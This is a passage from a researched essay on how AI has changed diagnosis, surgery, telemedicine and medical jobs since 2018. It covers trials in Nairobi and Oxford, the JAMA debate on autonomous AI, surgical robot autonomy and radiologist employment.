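Most of the accuracy seems to come from the underlying model rather than the panel. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model alone reached 78.6% accuracy at an average cost of $7,850 a case. With the panel, it reached 79.9% for $2,397, less than a third of the cost, or 85.5% for $7,184. Across models from several companies, the panel added an average of 11 percentage points. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also attributes much of the later improvement to stronger models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best.

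The gap between 83% and 36% reflects less badly on doctors than it seems to. The physicians were general practitioners and general internists, while a hospital would normally send patients like these to specialists or a whole team, and neither took part. The journal publishes such cases because they are baffling. The emergency result is more worrying for the profession because those complaints are everyday work.

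Neither set of cases involves dealing with a real patient. Vinod Khosla's argument for computers, as Oppenheimer retold it, was that patients forget or hide symptoms, but the simulated patient answers from a complete file. Nobody has to notice that a man looks sicker than his chart suggests, or decide whether an anxious person needs any tests. The exercise also did not establish what happens to patients afterwards, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

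Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already run a test closer to medical practice, which *Science* published in April 2026. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model the actual records of 76 emergency patients at successive points in their care, and two doctors rated its assessments without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The model matched or beat the attending physicians at each stage, and its lead was widest at the start, when the least information was available. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one case in which the model correctly suggested heart inflammation based on the patient's history of lupus.

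A system called Mira was similarly tested on more than 500 emergency cases. It diagnosed 87.1% correctly, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians reviewing the same records, according to NDTV's *AI matches and even beats doctors in some medical tasks*. These records already contain the work of whoever examined the patient and decided what to write down. But in these comparisons, the models now name the correct disease more often than doctors given the same written information, which was not true when Oppenheimer wrote it.

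### Sixteen clinics in Nairobi

Better diagnosis matters to patients only if it changes their care. The fullest evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers rather than doctors, with three years of training and a supervised year.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to use the tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda ran the new version on GPT-4o because it answered quickly, though it was not the strongest model even then.

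*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Korom works for Penda, and several co-authors work for OpenAI. Independent physicians who reviewed a selection of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits, which implies that roughly a third of visits without the tool contained such an error. The clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that initially drew a red signal fell from 45% to 35%.

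On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics then tested whether the tool affected patients' health. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Expert reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers who had AI. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference was still not statistically significant.

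This result is less discouraging than it may seem, because most patients at such clinics get better within two weeks whatever the clinician writes, so even a good tool has few failures to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues rule out a large benefit but not a small one, and detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. The tool costs four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be well worth having. The standard of care is already higher in richer countries, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the findings may not apply there.

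### When people ask a chatbot themselves

Oppenheimer's boldest forecast was that a device in the home would diagnose people without a clinician. The nearest thing to it so far is a general chatbot on a phone.

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this with 1,298 members of the British public and published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

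The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. They left out important details, or they picked another condition when the model had listed the right one among several. The Microsoft exercise cannot reveal this weakness because its player knows what to ask.

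The models in the Oxford trial are now old, and newer systems such as Google's AMIE can question the patient themselves. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that across 159 simulated consultations, physicians who assessed the interviews rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for human physicians. This addresses the problem in the Oxford trial fairly directly. But the patients were actors who knew their parts, and the doctors had to work by typed chat, which few are used to.

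ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, did worse in early 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave it 60 written cases in several variations. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. This is the most serious kind of error for a device that is supposed to replace a doctor's visit. It also differs from the failure in Oxford, because here the chatbot was given the facts.

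### Should a doctor check the machine?

For now, most hospitals that use diagnostic AI keep a doctor in charge of it. This works only if the doctor stays good enough to catch the AI's mistakes.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this assumption at four Polish colonoscopy centres in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres had begun using AI that highlights adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres started using it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

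A fall of six percentage points is large, and the doctors were experienced. But nobody assigned patients at random, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. In the later period, the detection rate was only 25.3% even with the AI, lower than before it was introduced, which is odd if lost skill is the whole explanation. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla drew on such findings in an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argued that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They concluded that AI alone would soon provide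 better care at these tasks than doctors working with or without AI. The article criticizes Robert Wachter, the physician whose earlier book described Watson's first years and who now expects AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class".

The central claim is that a human checker makes a more accurate AI's results worse. If a program is right in 999 of 1,000 cases and a doctor overrules it in ten, at least nine right answers become wrong, even if the doctor catches the program's one mistake. The article cites a review of 106 experiments in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

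The Nairobi trial offers some support that doesn't depend on simulations. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and considered 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and 40 neutral. Clinicians ignored 232 entirely, so even if those included all 82 of the doubtful ones, they ignored at least 150 good ones. But the trial had no group treated by the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether following the tool's advice would have left patients healthier.

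The argument also depends on knowing in advance that the machine is better at the task. The JAMA authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies still favour doctors, for instance on cases with unusual features. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical work. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of mental work in medicine by 2030, a far more cautious claim than the paper's title.

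Three of the four have money or a career at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company. His father Vinod, whose 80% estimate shaped Oppenheimer's chapter, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser, is also a partner at a firm that invests in health care, as The Medical Republic complains in *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. Vinod Khosla's companion essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, discloses that doctors supervise the AI at his son's company. So he has invested in the hybrid care that the article calls inferior, but the company could save a good deal of money if regulators stopped requiring doctors to supervise the AI.

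Topol replied that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real medical practice. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel largely agreed and blamed the lack of studies in real practice on missing rules for approval, liability and payment. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that in the Nairobi trial the paperwork and plans improved but the patients' results did not. Hospitals have learned over decades that a better score on a measurable step does not necessarily mean better care.

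At its annual meeting in June 2026, before the article appeared, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and never decide autonomously. Its chief executive, John Whyte, answered the JAMA authors in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by asking whether anyone with chest pain really wants to "be treated by an LLM". He added that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome. Whyte's reply also does not address the evidence about human checkers, since patients may do worse with a doctor even if they prefer one.

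Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, found the JAMA forecast plausible and questioned the common reassurance that doctors will still be needed for the human touch. He agreed that patients will always need it, but guessed that end-of-life conversations take up perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week, and a nurse or a palliative-care doctor could hold many of them. Oppenheimer had expected this kind of work, encouraging patients and explaining what the computer found, to keep doctors busy.

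## Surgical robots, telemedicine and medical jobs since 2018

The JAMA forecast that AI will overtake doctors at mental work leaves out surgery. Surgical software has to act on tissue that moves and bleeds, and a wrong cut can't be undone the way a diagnosis can be revised after a new test result.

### What became of Mazor and ViRob

The medical-device company Medtronic agreed to buy Mazor Robotics, which made robots for spine surgery, in September 2018, a month after Oppenheimer's Spanish edition came out. Medtronic (2018) put the price at $1.7 billion, or $1.3 billion after subtracting Mazor's cash and the Mazor shares Medtronic already owned. The next model of the robot, Mazor X Stealth Edition, went on sale in the United States in January 2019, according to Medtronic (2019). In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a newer system, Stealth AXiS, which Medtronic (2026)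 calls the first to combine planning, navigation and robotics for spine surgery. Michael Carter of Medtronic told Halvorson (2026) that some of the team had been working on the robotics since the Mazor purchase.

Microbot Medical never sold ViRob, the millimetre-wide robot that Oppenheimer had gone to Caesarea to see. Shoham had given Oppenheimer a date of 2020 or 2021, which passed without a product. In October 2022 the company suspended work on its self-cleaning drainage tube, the first intended use of ViRob. It returned the rights to the Technion's research foundation in July 2023, according to *Note 10* to its 2025 accounts. By the end of 2025 it had earned no revenue from any product, according to its *Form 10-K*. Microbot attributed the return of the rights to cost-cutting and a focus on its core business, so it remains unclear whether the micro-robot would have worked in patients.

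Microbot now sells one product, LIBERTY, a disposable robot that pushes and turns the thin wires and tubes doctors thread through blood vessels. The doctor steers it by remote control and can stand farther from the X-ray source. The FDA cleared it in September 2025, and Microbot began its full US launch in April 2026, as Endovascular Today's *Microbot Liberty Endovascular Robotic System Launched With Full Market Release* (2026) reports. Doctors have used it to block the vessels that feed fibroids in the womb and to treat arteries outside the heart and brain, according to AuntMinnie's *Microbot Medical launches Liberty robotic system nationwide*.

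AuntMinnie's *Microbot Medical reports over 100% revenue growth in Q2* (2026) adds that revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but a jump like that was likely because the full launch came at the start of the second quarter. LIBERTY reaches the arteries, as Shoham had promised a later micro-robot would, but it does so from outside the body, using ordinary wires and controlled by a doctor. Microbot has tested it between two hospital sites five miles apart, but only on a simulated heart, and the FDA's clearance does not cover operating at a distance.

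### How much robots do alone

Researchers grade surgical robots from level 0, no autonomy, to level 5, where no human takes part. At level 1, the surgeon controls the whole operation through the machine. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a count of 49 robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at level 1, three were at level 3, and none was higher.

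Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place some machines in routine use at level 4. One is a laser that reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up. Others are orthopaedic robots that mill bone to a plan the surgeon has approved. TSolution One, one of the three robots graded level 3 in the FDA count, also mills bone this way, so the two sources differ more over the grade than over what the robot does.

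Machines were therefore already doing parts of some operations by themselves when Kraft predicted it. They could because a surgeon can hold an eye or a bone still, measure it and plan every movement in advance. But a gallbladder changes shape whenever an instrument touches it, and no fixed sequence of movements fits every patient.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore addressed this problem in *SRT-H* with two learned programs. The upper one monitors the operation and issues instructions in ordinary language, either naming the next task or correcting a mistake. The lower one turns each instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The upper program can recover from the lower one's errors, which matters in a long procedure because a small early mistake can spoil the steps that follow.

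The team tested the system on eight gallbladders that were not used in its training, all outside a living body. The robot had to carry out 17 tasks, including identifying the ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). It succeeded on all eight without human help, and it still worked when the researchers changed its starting position and the tissue's appearance.

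Eight successes are too few to estimate reliably how often such a robot would fail. A robot that failed three times in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The tests also used tissue on a bench, which doesn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. Kim and colleagues claim autonomy only for steps of a procedure, not for an entire gallbladder removal.

A team in Seoul moved on to live animals in September 2026. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) clipped small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments to record their angle, depth and grip. They trained a program on 849 recordings from four live rabbits, then used it with two robot arms to try to remove the appendix from four others. The robot completed three of the four operations, including cutting tissue with an electric current.

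A surgeon had to tell the robot when to move from one phase to the next, for example from lifting the appendix to cutting it, because the software meant to judge this from video failed with the camera used in the live operations. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. Their method of collecting data may matter more than the operations on three rabbits, because it records the movements of hand-held instruments, which until now were lost when the operation ended. About three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a US sample from 2012 to 2019 used such instruments.

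In July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from live pigs. Surgeons guided the robots, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). The advance was the robots' size, which lets them fit where a human assistant would stand. The team hopes to use them on ships or in villages.

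### What the surgeon still does

Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to a figure Yee and colleagues cite. The US company Intuitive makes these robots, and a surgeon at a console moves the camera and every instrument. The newest model lets the surgeon feel how hard an instrument is pulling, but it does not decide where to cut. Surgeons also decide whether to operate, recognise unusual anatomy and take over when something goes wrong.

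Shoham had told Oppenheimer that surgeons would need a lot of programming experience. The laboratories in Baltimore and Seoul instead train their machines on recordings of surgeons operating as usual. Surgeons who use bone-milling robots approve a detailed plan, which is closer to what Shoham described, but they don't write the software.

Nordqvist raises a problem with training. The routine steps on which young surgeons learn are also the most likely to be automated first. A surgeon who has only supervised those steps may struggle to take over when the robot fails. The Polish colonoscopy figures raised a similar concern about experienced doctors.

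### Video visits before and after the pandemic

Kraft expected general practitioners to do much of their work by video. FAIR Health, a US non-profit that collects private insurance claims, found that telemedicine accounted for 0.15% of billed services in April 2019 and 13% in April 2020. The share then settled at around 5% in 2022 and 2023, about thirty times its level before the pandemic. This figure understates video's share of consultations, because billed services also include blood tests and operations, which can't be done by video.

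Fear of infection and a change in Medicare's payment rules both drove the jump. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, had paid for video visits chiefly when the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to make the call. It dropped those conditions in March 2020. The US health department counted about 840,000 Medicare telemedicine visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. Congress has extended the looser rules only for limited periods, and most of them lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. Clinics have little reason to reorganise around video visits when they can't be sure of payment next year.

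In Brazil, the medical profession held telemedicine back. The Federal Council of Medicine published rules in February 2019 that would have allowed video consultations, then withdrew them within weeks after doctors objected. An emergency law permitted video consultations in April 2020, and a permanent law followed in December 2022.

Kraft thought the tools would help most in remote places such as the Amazon, but those places have the worst internet connections. In a 2020 report on rural connectivity, the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture, the Inter-American Development Bank and Microsoft estimated that 37% of rural people in Latin America and the Caribbean had adequate internet service, compared with 71% of people in cities.

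A doctor on a screen cannot press on a painful abdomen, even with a perfect connection. This limit matters less in mental-health care, which consists largely of talking, and mental-health conditions have been the most common diagnosis in FAIR Health's telemedicine claims since 2020.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's advice

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

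Hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025, reported that US programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, though prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real gain was much smaller. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its census for 2024 that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. The college has an interest in reporting a shortage, but high vacancies and rising pay in the United States suggest a shortage there too.

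Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish mammography trial shows that he was partly right about images. His advice about training also assumed that a radiologist's job consists almost entirely of reading images and that the number of images stays about the same.

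If AI cut the time needed to read a scan by 30% while the number of scans grew by 20%, total reading time would fall to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of its old level. Hospitals would then need 16% fewer radiologists if radiologists did nothing but read scans.

But radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures, supervise scans and teach. A study at three Canadian hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If the other work grows in step with the number of scans, the demand for radiologists is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *sc*), where *g* is the growth in scans, *s* the share of time spent interpreting images and *c* the cut in interpretation time per scan.

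| Share of time spent reading | Cut in reading time | Growth in scans | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 20% | 16% fewer |
| 36% | 30% | 20% | 7% more |
| 36% | 60% | 20% | 6% fewer |
| 36% | 100% | 20% | 23% fewer |

The same 30% saving can therefore mean fewer radiologists or more, depending on what else they do. The second row's result is sensitive to how much that other work grows. If it did not grow at all, hospitals would need 6% fewer radiologists instead of 7% more. The last row is closest to what Hinton had in mind. Even if software did all the reading, most of the jobs would remain, and 56% growth in the number of scans would make up for the entire loss.

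### Doctors, nurses, carers and typists

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that from 2023 to 2033 employment would grow by 4% for physicians and surgeons, 6% for registered nurses and 21% for home health and personal care aides. The figure for aides is more consistent with Oppenheimer's view of carers than with the Oxford study's, though the projection could miss a sudden change in technology.

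Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes, are the clearest case of job loss. The bureau counted roughly 105,000 of them in 2008 and 57,000 in 2016, and expected a further fall of about 5% between 2023 and 2033. Most of the decline came before Oppenheimer's book. Speech recognition, electronic records that doctors fill in themselves, and the transfer of typing to lower-wage countries all contributed.

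Newer software listens to the consultation and drafts the note. Shull and Hahn (2025), in *SWOT Analysis of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, report that it can cut the time doctors spend writing notes by more than 20% and their after-hours work by 30%. This relieves doctors of a chore, but it could also threaten the jobs of scribes, whom clinics hire to sit in the room and type the notes.

### Why doctors' jobs have held up

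One explanation is demand, since older populations need more care and faster or cheaper scans encourage doctors to order more. A related one is that medicine was already short of staff, so time saved by AI goes to patients who would otherwise have waited. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States could lack up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. In *Prioritizing humanity in our AI future*, Ehrenfeld (2025), writing as immediate past president of the American Medical Association, says the country will not be able to train doctors fast enough over the next decade.

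Others point to rules. Someone has to answer for a mistake, and that is now usually the doctor or the hospital. Nordqvist cites a 2026 paper on liability in surgery that adds AI developers to those responsible but doesn't settle how to divide the blame. Topol includes regulation and payment among the main obstacles to medical AI. Hospitals also adopt new systems slowly, as IBM found when it tried to sell Watson.

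If demand protects doctors' jobs, their numbers could stay the same for decades even as software improves. But if the protection comes from rules and slow purchasing, employment could fall quickly once a regulator allows software to report scans alone and an insurer pays for it. High pay and unfilled posts are good evidence of strong demand today, but they also give hospitals a reason to push for that change.

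The case for a delayed effect is therefore stronger than ten years of steady employment suggests. Until recently, a hospital that bought single-purpose radiology software still needed someone to read the rest of the scan. A program that could report on any scan would not have that limitation. Its effect would probably appear first in vacancies, pay and training places, because hospitals can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone.

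Students have to decide much earlier. An American who enters medical school in 2026 and chooses radiology will usually finish training around 2036, so today's salaries are a poor guide to what the job will be like by then.
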